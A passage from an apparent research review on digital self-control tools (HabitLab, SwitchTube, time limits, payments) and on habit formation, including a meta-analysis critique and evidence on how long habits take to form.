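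On phones, more obstacles had no significant effect on the time people spent in other apps, although the estimated effect was an increase. The amount of time saved in the chosen apps is unclear. The paper reports that frequent obstacles reduced it by 37.3%, but the coefficient in its results table corresponds to a fall of only about 4%. If the saving was about 4%, people had very little time to move to other apps, and the experiment could easily have missed the shift.

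Kovacs and colleagues also looked for shifts in use between computers and phones and found no significant effect in either direction. But only 82 people had HabitLab on both, and the margins of error are wide. By a rough calculation from the published figures, more obstacles in the browser could have had an effect on time in the chosen phone apps anywhere from a 7% fall to a 22% rise. The researchers also could not see what people did on tablets or televisions.

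Differences in the tools and study designs may explain why the HabitLab and LocknType results seem to conflict. HabitLab's obstacles mostly made visits to a site shorter or less attractive, whereas LocknType stopped people when they had a phone in their hand and wanted something to do, so it makes sense that they would look for another app. LocknType also compared two weeks with a single earlier week and had no control group, so some of the rise in use of other apps may have had another cause. HabitLab's browser result is more trustworthy because its schedules were random, but it applies to browsing through links and gives little reason to think that someone locked out of one chatbot wouldn't just open another.

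### A focused mode that users can switch off

Blocking a whole app or site also blocks the useful parts. A person who blocks YouTube to avoid comedy clips can't use it to look up how to change a tyre. In 2023, Lukoff and colleagues presented SwitchTube, an Android app for watching YouTube videos. They built it to find out whether a tool could remove the distractions and still let users bring them back when they wanted.

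Their survey of 606 YouTube users found plenty of demand for change, with 40% already trying to take more control of their time on YouTube and another 8% planning to do so within a month. From these two groups, they recruited 46 people for a three-week field study. Participants used a different version of SwitchTube each week:

- Explore opened with a page of recommended videos and played the next video automatically. It also added the word "viral" to every search, to make the results more distracting.
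- Focus opened with a search box. It hid recommendations unless the user turned them on, and it had no autoplay or related videos.
- Switch let users change between the other two modes with one tap.

After a visit, the app sometimes asked participants to rate it from 1 to 7. The table shows the median of participants' average ratings and the median time they spent in each version.

| | Explore | Focus | Switch |
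|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Support for personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes in the week | 117 | 145 | 107 |

Explore came last on all three ratings, but the researchers had made it distracting on purpose, and its recommendations, unlike YouTube's, were not personalised. The comparison between Focus and Switch is more informative. Switch scored higher on all three, though only the difference in satisfaction was statistically significant. Participants also always used Switch last, so they may have rated it higher because they were more familiar with the app by then.

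Participants changed modes a median of 8.5 times in the Switch week, partly out of curiosity but also to suit what they were doing. They often searched for a particular video in Focus, watched it and then turned on Explore to see related ones. One participant preferred Focus for educational videos because it helped them avoid "wasting time watching senseless videos".

Nothing holds users to the focused mode, which makes it look like a poor commitment device. Lukoff and colleagues concede that it lacks the usual penalty for breaking a commitment, but argue that it helped anyway because people didn't see the tempting videos in the first place. Someone who opens YouTube to find a repair video has to resist a page of recommendations before typing a word. In Focus, that person can search first, and won't be tempted to turn the recommendations on without first remembering that they exist.

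That seems right for a single visit, but the study doesn't show that it lasts. HabitLab users also had an easy choice at the start of a visit, and most of those who kept answering ended up choosing no obstacle. Participants had SwitchTube's toggle for only a week, which is too short for the same change to show. The researchers also didn't record what people watched on YouTube itself. Before the study, participants estimated that they spent a median of 87 minutes a day in YouTube's mobile app, or about ten hours a week. They spent less than two hours in SwitchTube during its Switch week. Anyone who wanted recommendations could still get much better ones by opening YouTube.

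A focused mode that is easy to turn off therefore probably won't hold people to their commitment if they are already tempted to turn it off, but it can help people who tend to get sidetracked from something they meant to do. The same would apply to a chatbot mode that holds back answers. A student who wants to work through a problem might benefit from it even if the full answer is one tap away, but a student who wants to finish the homework by midnight will tap to get the answer.

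GoalKeeper let people change their limit only once a week, which was a compromise. In interviews before the study, some people said they wouldn't use the app if they could never change their limit, while the researchers worried that unlimited changes would make the lock pointless. The weekly change gave people a way to deal with a long journey or an unexpected visit without letting them change the limit every evening. Even so, more than half of the participants raised their limit in the week when the phone locked until midnight.

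## How much the tools reduce use, and what remains afterwards

Results for individual tools differ so widely that it is hard to say what a typical one achieves. LocknType barely changed the time people spent in their locked apps, while HabitLab's hard obstacles made Facebook visits much shorter. In their 2023 review, Monge Roffarello and De Russis tried to estimate the tools' overall effect by combining the results of several studies, in what they describe as the first meta-analysis of self-control tools.

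Of the 62 papers in the review, 37 tested a tool, in 43 separate studies. The studies had a median of 36 participants, usually students, and a median length of 21 days. In the most common design, researchers recorded people's ordinary use for a week and then switched the tool on for two weeks. Only five studies ran for more than two months, and all five used data from people who had already installed the tool.

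Only nine papers reported enough data to compare the time people spent with and without a tool. Two had extreme results, so the reviewers dropped them and combined the other seven. The pooled effect (Hedges' g) was 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.68.

### What an effect of 0.47 means in minutes

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages as a fraction of the spread in the data:

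g = (average use before the tool − average use with the tool) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how far people typically are from the average, and "pooled" means that it combines the spread before and during use of the tool. Dividing by it lets reviewers combine a study of total phone time with a study of Facebook time, even though the minutes are very different. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

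Multiplying g by the standard deviation converts the effect to minutes. If people's daily time in a group of distracting apps has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, an effect of 0.47 would save 28 minutes a day, with a confidence interval from 16 to 41. For a single website with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the same effect would save about nine. Both standard deviations are illustrative.

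The confidence interval describes the average effect across studies. Someone about to build or install a new tool would learn more from the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a similar new study would probably fall. It runs from 0.03 to 0.91 standard deviations. If daily use has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, that is a reduction of about 2 to 55 minutes a day.

### Why the pooled effect is probably too high

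The reviewers compared people's use with a tool to their use before they had it. They left out any control groups so that all seven studies would be comparable, so the estimate includes any fall in use that would have happened without the tools.

People can also change, or say that they have changed, simply because they are in a study. One of the seven studies, *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues, 2020), only changed Facebook's background from light grey to white for its control group. Those students reported significantly less overuse while the background was white, but their recorded time on the site did not change significantly.

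When a study tested several versions of a tool, the reviewers used only the version that performed best. For GoalKeeper, that was presumably the lock until midnight. Even if all the versions were equally good, one would come out ahead by chance, so picking the best result each time tends to inflate the estimate.

The seven studies were also small. The largest final analysis included 61 people and compared two days without the tool with two days with it. Four of the studies had confidence intervals that included zero, so on their own they could not show that the tool reduced use.

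The reviewers don't make clear which studies they removed. They give a total of 255 participants, but the numbers in their table add up to 232. The missing 23 match the number of participants in the MyTime study, and although the text attributes the larger outlier to another team, it cites the outlier with MyTime's reference number. The estimated effect for that study was very large, with a confidence interval that started at nearly 2 standard deviations. MyTime's users cut their total phone use by 33 minutes a day, which would be two standard deviations only if most people's daily use were within about 17 minutes of the average, and that is hard to believe. The reviewers had to read the study's figures off a chart, which may have caused the error.

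Dropping MyTime made the estimate lower and more believable. The other excluded study was the largest of the nine, a four-week test with 210 students. The remaining seven have fairly similar results, partly because the two studies whose results differed were removed.

Publication bias could also have raised the estimate. Researchers whose tool fails may never publish the result, so a meta-analysis may include only the successes. To check for this, the reviewers plotted each study's effect against its precision. If small studies with poor results are missing, the plot should look lopsided. Theirs looked fairly symmetrical, and they concluded that they could exclude publication bias. But with only seven points, a plot can look symmetrical by chance, so publication bias is still possible.

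Most of these problems push the estimate up, so the true average is probably below 0.47. The estimate also applies only to the first few weeks, because the seven studies lasted 23 days on average, including the time before the tool was switched on.

### What happens when a tool is removed

Suppose someone spends an hour a day on Facebook, and a tool brings this down to 40 minutes. If the study ends there, nobody can tell whether the person has learned to use Facebook less or would increase their use again without the tool. To find out, researchers have to remove the tool and keep recording their use, in what is called a withdrawal phase.

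Many people stop using these tools, so it matters whether use stays lower after the tool is gone. If a tool cuts use from an hour to 40 minutes but use returns to an hour as soon as the tool is removed, it saves time only while people keep it, and a good result in week two is weak evidence about the rest of the year. If use stays at 40 minutes, even a tool that most people delete after a month could be worth having.

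Only four of the 43 studies had a withdrawal phase. Those four had 135 participants in total, and one had only three participants. From the other three studies, Monge Roffarello and De Russis conclude that the changes mostly disappear when the tool is removed, and that the main lasting effect is a change in how people see themselves, such as a greater sense of control. Of the two studies that measured time on Facebook, one supports this conclusion better than the other.

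Lyngs and colleagues recruited 58 Oxford students who felt that Facebook often distracted them, and recorded their Facebook use on their laptops for six weeks. In the middle two weeks, a browser extension hid the newsfeed from one group. It prompted another group to say why they had opened Facebook, then reminded them of their answer a few minutes later in a banner that grew until they pressed snooze. In the last two weeks, everyone had the normal site.

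With the reminders, the median number of visits fell from 29 a day to 11, and the median time from 27 minutes to 15. When the reminders stopped, students still made only about ten visits a day, but their time on the site returned to nearly its original level, according to the 2023 review. If both results are right, these students then made fewer but longer visits than before the reminders, as LocknType's users did.

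Some of the lasting changes were in how students thought about Facebook. Several in the reminder group said they still asked themselves why they were opening the site, and one said opening it was "not the reflex anymore". Students whose newsfeed had been removed reported less passive scrolling after it was restored than before it was removed, and a few said it interested them less. But browser records showed the fall in visits, so the lasting changes in this study went beyond self-perception.

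The lasting drop in laptop visits may not mean that the students used Facebook less. Nearly all of them also had Facebook on their phones, which the researchers did not monitor. In the reminder group, 86% said that the extension had changed how they divided their use between laptop and phone, compared with 6% of the control group. Some had moved to the phone for things the extension made annoying, such as messaging. A student who got used to answering messages on the phone during those two weeks might well have carried on, which would have kept laptop visits down. The groups were also small, with about 15 students each, and the researchers ran many statistical tests. They present the study as exploratory.

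In *Good Vibrations*, Okeke, Sobolev and colleagues (2018) used a more irritating method. Once people passed their daily Facebook limit, their phones vibrated every five seconds until they left the app. The limit was either two five-minute visits or half their usual use. The participants were workers in India who did small paid tasks online, and the researchers had not selected them for wanting to cut down. Of the 78 who enrolled, 50 completed the three-week study, including 34 in the groups with vibration.

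In the week with vibration, those 34 people spent about 8.5 minutes a day less on Facebook than in the week before, a fall of 23%, while the control group's use stayed about the same. The vibration group opened the app as often as before, which makes sense because the vibration started only once the app was open. In the third week, without vibration, the effect size fell from 0.54 to 0.23 and was no longer statistically significant.

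The evidence on whether the reduction persisted is inconclusive, because a study of 34 people could easily miss an effect of 0.23. The paper's results section also describes the evidence as inconclusive, although its abstract says that the reduction did not persist. Use clearly moved back towards its old level, but some of the reduction may have lasted the week.

Of the 31 participants who answered a final survey, 28 also said that the app's display of their time on Facebook had made them more aware of their habits. The survey answers may not be very reliable, though, because 26 people said that the vibration irritated them, but only 21 respondents had been in a group whose phones vibrated. When the researchers contacted participants again a year later, 21 replied. Nineteen thought it was important to regulate time spent on apps, but none of the 21 used an app to do it.

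Monge Roffarello and De Russis think use drifts back because most of these tools only display usage or enforce limits and don't help people form new habits.

### Limits that kept working for 12 weeks

The best evidence on time limits comes from a much larger experiment, which the Hamilton Project cites in its account of optional limits. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. These did not mention phone use, so they should not have attracted only people who wanted to cut down. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded how long they used other apps. The analysis covers 1,933 people and focuses on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, people spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps.

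The researchers randomly gave 60% of participants an extra feature that let them set a daily limit for each app. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Depending on the version, people could get more time immediately, after a wait of two to 20 minutes, or not at all that day.

Over 12 weeks, people with this feature spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the six kinds of app than people without it, a reduction of 16%. The effect faded only slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week, six weeks after the last survey. By then, 78% of people with the feature still had limits that would have restricted their original use.

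Applied to people's earlier use, these limits would have removed 53 minutes a day across all apps. The actual saving was much smaller, mainly because people gave themselves extra time. People also spent about 12 of the 22 minutes they saved on other apps on the phone, where they were less likely to have set a limit. Total phone use therefore fell by only about ten minutes a day, and people estimated that they spent about four minutes more on the same services on other devices.

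Even so, the limits lasted far better than HabitLab's obstacles, probably in part because they stayed in place until people changed them, so people did not have to choose them again at each visit. Any change took effect too late to allow more use that evening. The researchers also helped people set limits that matched the amount of use they considered ideal. Participants received $25 if they answered all the surveys and kept Phone Dashboard installed, but they earned nothing for setting a limit.

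This result is more trustworthy than the pooled effect from the meta-analysis because people were randomly assigned to have the tool or not, and were followed for longer. The experiment shows that a limit can keep working for three months, but not what happens after it is removed, because the researchers never removed the limits.

### A payment whose effect outlasted it

Allcott and colleagues randomly offered a quarter of the participants money to use the six kinds of app less. For three weeks, these people earned $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use, up to $150. Then the payments stopped, and Phone Dashboard kept recording their use for six more weeks.

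| Period | Reduction compared with people not offered the payment |
|---|---|
| Three weeks of payment | 56 minutes a day |
| First three weeks afterwards | 19 minutes a day |
| Next three weeks | 12 minutes a day |

About a third of the reduction remained in the first three weeks without payment, and about a fifth in the next three. The comparison with a randomly chosen group rules out explanations such as the time of year or changes in the pandemic. This is the clearest sign in these studies that using an app less for a while makes people use it less later.

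A limit might not have the same lasting effect as a payment, because people who were paid had to find their own ways to stay off Facebook, while people with a limit could rely partly on the app. The payment caused no detectable shift to other apps, but about half of the time saved by the limits was spent on other apps. The researchers do not know why the results differed.

### Habit as a stock of past use

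The three economists call this lasting effect habit formation, but they mean something broader than a habit in the psychological sense. In their model, each person carries a stock of past use. The larger the stock, the more the person wants to use the apps now. The stock changes from one three-week period to the next according to a simple rule:

next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)

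The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the stock that carries over from one period to the next. The researchers estimate it at about 0.3, so the effect of past use fades quite fast. Combined with their estimate of how strongly the stock affects use, this implies that cutting use by one minute a day in one period directly reduces it by 0.34 minutes a day in the next period and 0.10 in the one after.

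For example, a reduction of 56 minutes while the payment is in effect leads to a reduction of 0.34 × 56, or 19 minutes, in the following period. In the period after that, about six minutes remain from the original reduction, and the 19-minute reduction adds about six more, for a total of 12. The researchers chose the two estimates to reproduce exactly the results in the table, so the match doesn't test the model.

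The limits provide a better test of the model, which predicts their effect less well. If using the apps less shrinks the habit stock, people with limits should have found the apps a little less attractive each period, and the effect of the limits should have grown. The limits cut use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, that reduction should have reached about 41 minutes a day in the fourth three-week period, but it had shrunk to 19 by the last week.

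Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the model predicts the effect of the limits will grow over time, while the experiment found no such growth. They suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits and to payments. Either explanation would weaken the hope that people will gradually stop needing a time limit. Their best-known estimate is that people would use these apps 48 minutes less a day, or 31% less, if they had no problems with self-control. About half of that reduction comes from the predicted growth that the experiment did not find.

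The model doesn't specify what the stock consists of. It could include habits in the psychological sense, but other things could also keep use lower. Someone who posts less for three weeks gets fewer replies to come back to, and someone who reads in the evenings instead may discover that they enjoy it. The researchers mention learning and social connections as possible explanations alongside automatic responses to cues. Any of these would make the effect of the payment last, so the experiment doesn't show that people's phone use became less automatic.

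Before the payments began, participants in the payment group predicted that they would still use the apps less after the payments stopped, and if anything they overestimated the reduction. People who expect a change to last by itself have little reason to keep a tool that supports it.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to the experiment in a policy brief, *Digital addiction*, and list reasons to be careful with the results. The experiment took place in 2020, when the pandemic had increased screen time and short-video feeds were much less common. The participants were adult volunteers with an average age of 34. The authors also think the limits would have had a smaller effect if people had received the feature without the guided set-up, as most phone owners do.

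### More recent trials

Later trials are smaller or shorter. Mertens and co-authors (2026) randomly assigned 35 of 70 iPhone users to get a full-screen reminder when a session in a social media app passed a limit they had set. They could then quit or continue. After three weeks, the results were mixed, with no significant reduction in problematic social media use. The researchers recommend further work on long-term effects.

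*Planning a digital detox* describes a trial with far more people, 787, but no enforcement. Half of them wrote up to three plans for using their phones less and three for coping with difficulties. Over the next three weeks, the plans had no significant effect on total recorded phone time. The guided set-up in the American experiment also asked people to plan, so this result suggests that the limits themselves caused much of the reduction there, although the two kinds of planning differed.

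One trial from 2025 did follow people after a period of reduced use. Pieh and colleagues had students cut their phone time to two hours a day or less for three weeks, mainly to see whether this would improve their mental health. According to sportärztezeitung, a German sports medicine magazine, the students had fewer depressive symptoms, slept better and felt less stressed than the control group. Yet after the three weeks, their screen time rose to its original level. A lasting reduction of 8%, like the 12 minutes a day that remained in the payment group, might have been too small for this trial to detect, but a larger reduction did not last, even though the students had just felt its benefits.

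## How a habit of moderate use forms

Trials of reduced phone use often last three weeks, which may be too short for a new habit to form. In Pieh and colleagues' trial, students' screen time rose again afterwards. The students also had little to practise, because a two-hour limit doesn't specify an action or a situation in which to do it.

### From a cue to an automatic action

Suppose a woman wants to stop scrolling in bed, so she decides to put her phone on a charger in the kitchen each night after brushing her teeth. On the first evening she has to remember the plan and resist taking the phone to bed. Brushing her teeth is a good cue because she does it every night in the same place, whether or not she is thinking about her phone. Each time she follows it by taking the phone to the kitchen, the link between the two actions grows stronger. Eventually she takes the phone there without having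 to decide to.

Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024) explain in *What is habit and how can it be used* that people build the link between a setting and an action by repeating the action in that setting. Researchers usually measure the link's strength by automaticity, the degree to which the action happens without deliberate intention. They ask people how far they agree that the action is something they do "without thinking" or would find hard not to do.

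Rebar and colleagues (2025) asked people about their current behaviour six times a day for a week. People had started 65% of the behaviours out of habit, and 76% matched their intentions. At least 41% must therefore have been both habitual and intended, so a habit doesn't have to work against a person's goals.

Reward also matters, but it may have to come from the action itself. Judah (2015) found that a new behaviour became more automatic for people who found it rewarding, and not just because they did it more often. A positive view of the behaviour's results predicted neither how often people did it nor how automatic it became. If the same holds for phone use, keeping a good novel beside her bed may help the woman more than reading an article about sleep.

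After enough repetition, a cue can keep triggering a behavior even when the person no longer wants the reward. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* describes experiments in which animals learned to press a lever for food. After long training, they kept responding to the cue even when they were no longer hungry. Someone who keeps opening an app that has bored them for months may be doing much the same. Bürgler, Milyavskaya and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes a Habit* that researchers know relatively little about what, beyond repetition and reward, helps a habit develop.

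### If-then plans

The woman's decision about the charger is an implementation intention, or if-then plan. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) contrast such plans with ordinary goals, which name only the result a person wants, such as less scrolling at night. The "if" part of a plan gives the time and place, and the "then" part gives the action. The plan is meant to make the situation prompt the action by forming in advance some of the link between them that repetition would otherwise build slowly.

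Gollwitzer and Oettingen cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, in which such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. In a later meta-analysis of 642 tests, the effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when people used the if-then wording, rehearsed the plan and were highly motivated. Most of this research concerns goals other than using a phone less.

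Existing habits make a new intention harder to carry out. Adriaanse and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which changing people's intentions had a large effect on their behaviour (an effect size of 0.74) when circumstances didn't favour habits, but a much smaller one (0.22) when they did. People check their phones often and in the same few places, so an intention to change phone use is probably one of the harder ones to carry out.

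That may partly explain why the plans in the "digital detox" trial had no significant effect. Another possible reason is that people wrote them only once. *Behavior Change Support Systems from a Self-Control Theory Perspective*, Enkmann's 2026 review of 49 studies, cites a large study of online education in which one planning session was not enough to keep people to their study plans. A plan can also succeed without changing total phone time much. If the woman spends ten minutes scrolling in bed and three hours on her phone during the day, following her charger plan perfectly would cut her phone time by about 5%.

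### Why a replacement works better than "don't"

"Use the phone less" is hard to turn into a habit because not using a phone isn't an action a person can repeat on cue. A person spends almost the whole day not opening Instagram, and no particular moment of that counts as practice.

An if-then plan at least specifies when to act, but its wording matters. In *Setting One's Mind on Action*, Gollwitzer (2015) describes a teacher who wants to stay friendly to a student who keeps making outrageous requests. She can plan not to get upset, to answer in a friendly way or to ignore the request. For someone who opens Instagram whenever they wait for the kettle, the equivalent plans would be "then I won't open Instagram", "then I'll empty the dishwasher" and "then I'll ignore the urge".

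A plan such as "When I put the kettle on, I won't open Instagram" can backfire. In *Planning what not to eat*, Evers and colleagues (2011) found that when people planned not to give their usual response in a certain situation, the plan strengthened the unhealthy habit they wanted to break. The researchers had predicted this from earlier work on how people process negations. To understand "I won't open Instagram", a person has to think of Instagram, so each rehearsal of the plan links the app to the kettle again.

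A plan that names a replacement for a habit gives the cue another response to trigger. *Breaking habits with implementation intentions* (Adriaanse and colleagues, 2011) reports three experiments on which response came to mind more readily in the situation that triggers the habit. Without a plan, the habitual response came to mind more readily than the alternative. With a plan that named the alternative, it no longer did. This gives the person a fairer choice between the two, but the experiments didn't test whether a new habit replaced the old one months later.

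A good replacement probably has to meet the same need as the old action. Someone waiting for a kettle wants something to do for two minutes, so a plan to meditate for half an hour won't fit. If they have no replacement ready, they may turn to another app, as LocknType's users often did.

People may still be able to learn to hold back, but there is little evidence that the training lasts. Enkmann's review includes five computer exercises in which people practised withholding a response to a particular temptation, such as pictures of unhealthy food. Three had a significant effect. In one case, however, the benefit was gone after seven days without training, and a second experiment failed to reproduce it.

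### How long the habit takes

The best-known estimate comes from Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*. They asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose a new healthy behaviour and tie it to a daily event, for example by eating fruit with lunch or running for 15 minutes before dinner. For 12 weeks, participants reported online whether they had done it and rated how automatic it felt on a scale from 0 to 42. The researchers paid them £30 for taking part but nothing for doing the behaviour.

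Automaticity usually rose quickly at first and then levelled off. A simple version of the curve is:

A(t) = A_max × (1 − e^(−ct))

Here A(t) is automaticity on day t, A_max is the plateau and c sets how fast automaticity approaches it. Automaticity rises each day by the same share of the remaining gap, so the first repetitions add the most. Lally and colleagues used a slightly more general equation that allowed starting scores above zero, but the median starting score was only 3 out of 42.

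A curve like this never quite reaches its plateau, so the researchers calculated when each person would reach 95% of it. The median was 66 days, and the range was 18 to 254 days.

At the same 95% point, e^(−ct) equals 0.05, so c is about 3 divided by the number of days taken to reach that point. For someone who takes 66 days, c is about 0.045, and by day 21 that person has reached 1 − e^(−0.045 × 21), or about 61% of the plateau. For someone who takes 254 days, c is about 0.012, and that person has reached only 22% of the plateau by day 21. The table gives results for other dates.

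| Days needed to reach 95% of the plateau | Day 14 | Day 21 | Day 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (the fastest person) | 90% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 66 (the median) | 47% | 61% | 98% |
| 254 (the slowest person) | 15% | 22% | 63% |

In a typical study of a self-control tool, people use the tool for only two weeks. By then, the median person would be less than halfway to the plateau where a habit stops getting stronger, even if the tool got them to repeat the same action after the same cue every day. Few tools do that, so most of these studies may have had no new habit to measure.

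These figures are idealised. The curve fitted well for only 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data, and many of the others had done the behaviour less consistently. Although all the participants had volunteered to form a habit, Lally and colleagues estimate that about half didn't do the behaviour consistently enough to form one. The percentages are also relative to each person's own plateau, so someone can reach 95% of a low plateau and still need to think about the action every time.

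The study lasted only 84 days, so the longest times are extrapolations. At least a quarter of the 39 people had an estimated time of 102 days or more. The median is also uncertain with so few people. In *The Shape of Habits*, de Wit, Bieleke and colleagues planned a replication with 800 people in Amsterdam, Cambridge, Konstanz and Helsinki. They also planned to test an S-shaped curve, in which automaticity barely increases at first. If that curve is right, two weeks would achieve even less than the table suggests.

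After a single missed day, automaticity fell by an average of only 0.29 points on the 42-point scale, and it usually recovered once the person did the behaviour again. An app that resets a 40-day streak to zero after one late night therefore makes the setback look larger than it is. Missing a whole week may be more serious, since Lally and colleagues cite a study of exercise in which week-long lapses predicted worse attendance later.

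### Newer estimates

*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants. Only four reported how long a habit took to form. Two gave medians, of 59 and 66 days, but the second is Lally and colleagues' own result, so only the first is independent. In the 59-day study, times ranged from 4 to 335 days, and only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit. The means were longer. One study that relied on participants' own judgment found a mean of 91 days, and another found 106 days for morning stretching and 154 for evening stretching.

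Singh and colleagues advise people to expect a habit to take two to five months to form. That is reasonable for flossing or drinking water, but they excluded studies about stopping a behaviour, such as reducing social media use. The closest behaviour they analysed was sitting less, the only one without a significant improvement in habit scores. Its estimated effect was 0.24, compared with 1.11 for flossing. Only one study covered sitting, and its margin of error was wide, but the result fits the idea that doing less of something is harder to make automatic.

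All of these estimates rely on people's reports of their own habits. In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation*, Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) instead used more than 12 million recorded observations of gym attendance and 40 million of handwashing in hospitals. They used a program to find the circumstances that best predicted each person's behaviour, such as the day of the week. They counted a habit as formed once the predictability of the person's behaviour had roughly levelled off. This typically took months for the gym and weeks for handwashing.

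A likely reason for the difference is that hospital staff wash their hands many times a shift, whereas few people go to the gym more than once a day. People have just as many chances to practice with phones and chatbots. Someone who writes down a first attempt before opening a chatbot could do so ten times in a working day, while the woman with the charger gets one repetition a night. By the same reasoning, the habit of opening the chatbot first could also form within weeks.

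Predictability is an imperfect sign of habit, though. Caltech's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits* reports that 69% of gymgoers tended to go on the same days of the week, but a class timetable could also explain that. Some hospital staff may already have had the handwashing habit when the records began. These doubts are difficult to settle with laboratory experiments because, according to *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024), habits are extremely hard to produce there.

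### When the reminder becomes the cue

An app can help with repetition by sending a reminder. If the woman's phone buzzes at ten every night, she will probably miss fewer evenings. But a habit forms around whatever reliably comes before the action, so she may learn to go to the kitchen when the phone buzzes, and brushing her teeth may never become the cue. Her record would look equally good whichever cue she learned, and the difference would show only after she deleted the app.

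The woman's habit may be intact but no longer have a cue, which makes this different from ordinary relapse after a tool is gone. It also differs from ignoring a prompt that has become too familiar. The better she responds to the buzz, the easier it is to overlook that she depends on it.

A habit that relies on an app's notifications is at risk when someone uninstalls the app, but a set time or an event in their routine can still serve as a cue. In a trial that Singh and colleagues reviewed, people who planned to act at a set time did about as well as those who planned to act after part of their routine. Lally and colleagues still chose events over times, because a person has to keep checking the clock to notice that it is ten o'clock, while finishing breakfast is hard to miss.

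Reminders also make habit studies harder to interpret. De Wit and colleagues emailed participants a questionnaire every morning and asked who received a notification about it, since notifications might affect how consistently people did the behaviour. Lally and colleagues also asked participants to report on their behaviour daily. People who filled in more questionnaires didn't have noticeably different habit-formation curves, which is reassuring. But the study ended when the daily reports did, so it can't show whether the habits lasted without them.

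A designer could reduce this dependence by having the reminder point to a lasting cue. A message at dinner time could say "after you brush your teeth tonight", so that the woman has to notice the moment herself. The app could then skip the message on randomly chosen days. If she still puts the phone in the kitchen on those days, the habit no longer depends on the app, and the messages can stop. Enkmann recommends trials that randomly switch features on and off like this, although mainly to find out which features work.

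Pinder and colleagues reviewed behaviour-change software in *Digital Behaviour Change Interventions to Break and Form Habits* (2018). According to Lyngs and colleagues' summary, they argue that most theories behind such software assume people act on deliberate reasoning, whereas lasting change depends on breaking and forming habits and so calls for a dual-systems account. A reminder to decide afresh every evening still relies on deliberate reasoning, so the user may decide well each time without forming a habit.

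### Whether habits beat restrictions

Enkmann's review gives little support for the idea that software should always build habits instead of restricting use, even if tools lose much of their effect once people remove them. It covers 72 features that people could use on themselves, for goals from eating better to spending less time online, and sorts them by how they support self-control. A feature counted as effective if it significantly and consistently changed at least one relevant behaviour.

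| Approach | Effective |
|---|---|
| **Changing the situation** | **20 of 24 (83%)** |
| Blocks, removed content and waiting periods | 4 of 6 |
| Goal reminders at the moment of choice | 7 of 7 |
| Tracking at the moment of choice | 6 of 8 |
| **Changing how people think** | **20 of 38 (53%)** |
| Goal setting or feedback with if-then plans | 14 of 21 |
| Goal setting or feedback without if-then plans | 3 of 8 |
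| **Training self-control** | **3 of 10 (30%)** |

Features that changed the situation did best, such as one that made online shoppers wait before checking out and another that hid Facebook's newsfeed. If-then plans also seemed to help, since goal-setting tools that included them succeeded about twice as often as those that didn't. Tools with these plans worked in 14 of 21 cases (67%), the same rate as blocks and other restrictive features, which worked in four of six. There were only six restrictive features, so one more success would have raised their rate to 83%.

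The two groups of features also mostly targeted different behaviours. Of the 24 features that changed the situation, 17 were for digital behaviour, such as screen time or online shopping, compared with only two of the 38 that worked on people's thinking. The review therefore largely compares restrictions on screens with plans for food and exercise. It may be easier to get someone to close a website than to go for a run, whatever the method.

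Counting successes also ignores effect size and study quality, and it gives a tiny laboratory experiment as much weight as a large field trial. In addition, one person did all the screening. Enkmann therefore treats the percentages as descriptions, not as estimates of how well each approach works.

The review's main limitation for the argument about habits is that it counts whether behaviour changed, not whether the change lasted without the tool. Enkmann compares features that alter the situation to a prosthesis, which probably helps only while the person wears it. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the effect of time limits did not grow over 12 weeks, which fits that comparison.

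A website blocker can still be a better choice than a habit because it works on the first evening. The median person takes about two months to form a habit, and many people never do. Someone who is happy to leave a blocker running for years doesn't need the habit. Habits matter more for people who are likely to delete the blocker, and on devices it doesn't cover, such as a work computer or a friend's tablet.

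A lock and a habit can also work together. If the woman's phone locked at ten, she would have less reason to keep it by the bed during the weeks when the walk to the kitchen still took effort. But the lock could become the cue, just as a reminder could, so she would need to try some evenings without it. She would also have to keep the routine going until it became easy. It probably helps that charging the phone in the kitchen was her own idea, since Singh and colleagues report that people formed stronger habits when they had chosen the behaviour themselves.

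## Limits people choose and limits imposed on them

The woman who charges her phone in the kitchen had the idea herself. If her partner had locked the phone at ten every night, she would have scrolled just as little in bed while the lock was on. Her behavior after the lock came off would depend partly on whether she had come to agree with the rule.

### How an outside rule becomes one's own

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing in the 1970s, is the best-known account of how people come to accept rules. According to the theory, everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (being able to do what one sets out to do) and relatedness (feeling close to other people and mattering to them). People are more likely to adopt a rule when following it meets these needs. A person can follow a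 rule and still be autonomous, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice because it makes sense.

The theory describes several steps between obeying a rule and accepting it as one's own. Suppose a girl's parents set her phone to block social media at nine each evening. The last column of the table is a prediction from the theory, not a finding.

| Type of motivation | Why she stops at nine | If her parents remove the block |
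|---|---|---|
| External | The phone locks, and getting round it would start an argument | She goes back to scrolling |
| Introjected | She would feel guilty if she carried on | She stops on some nights and feels bad on the others |
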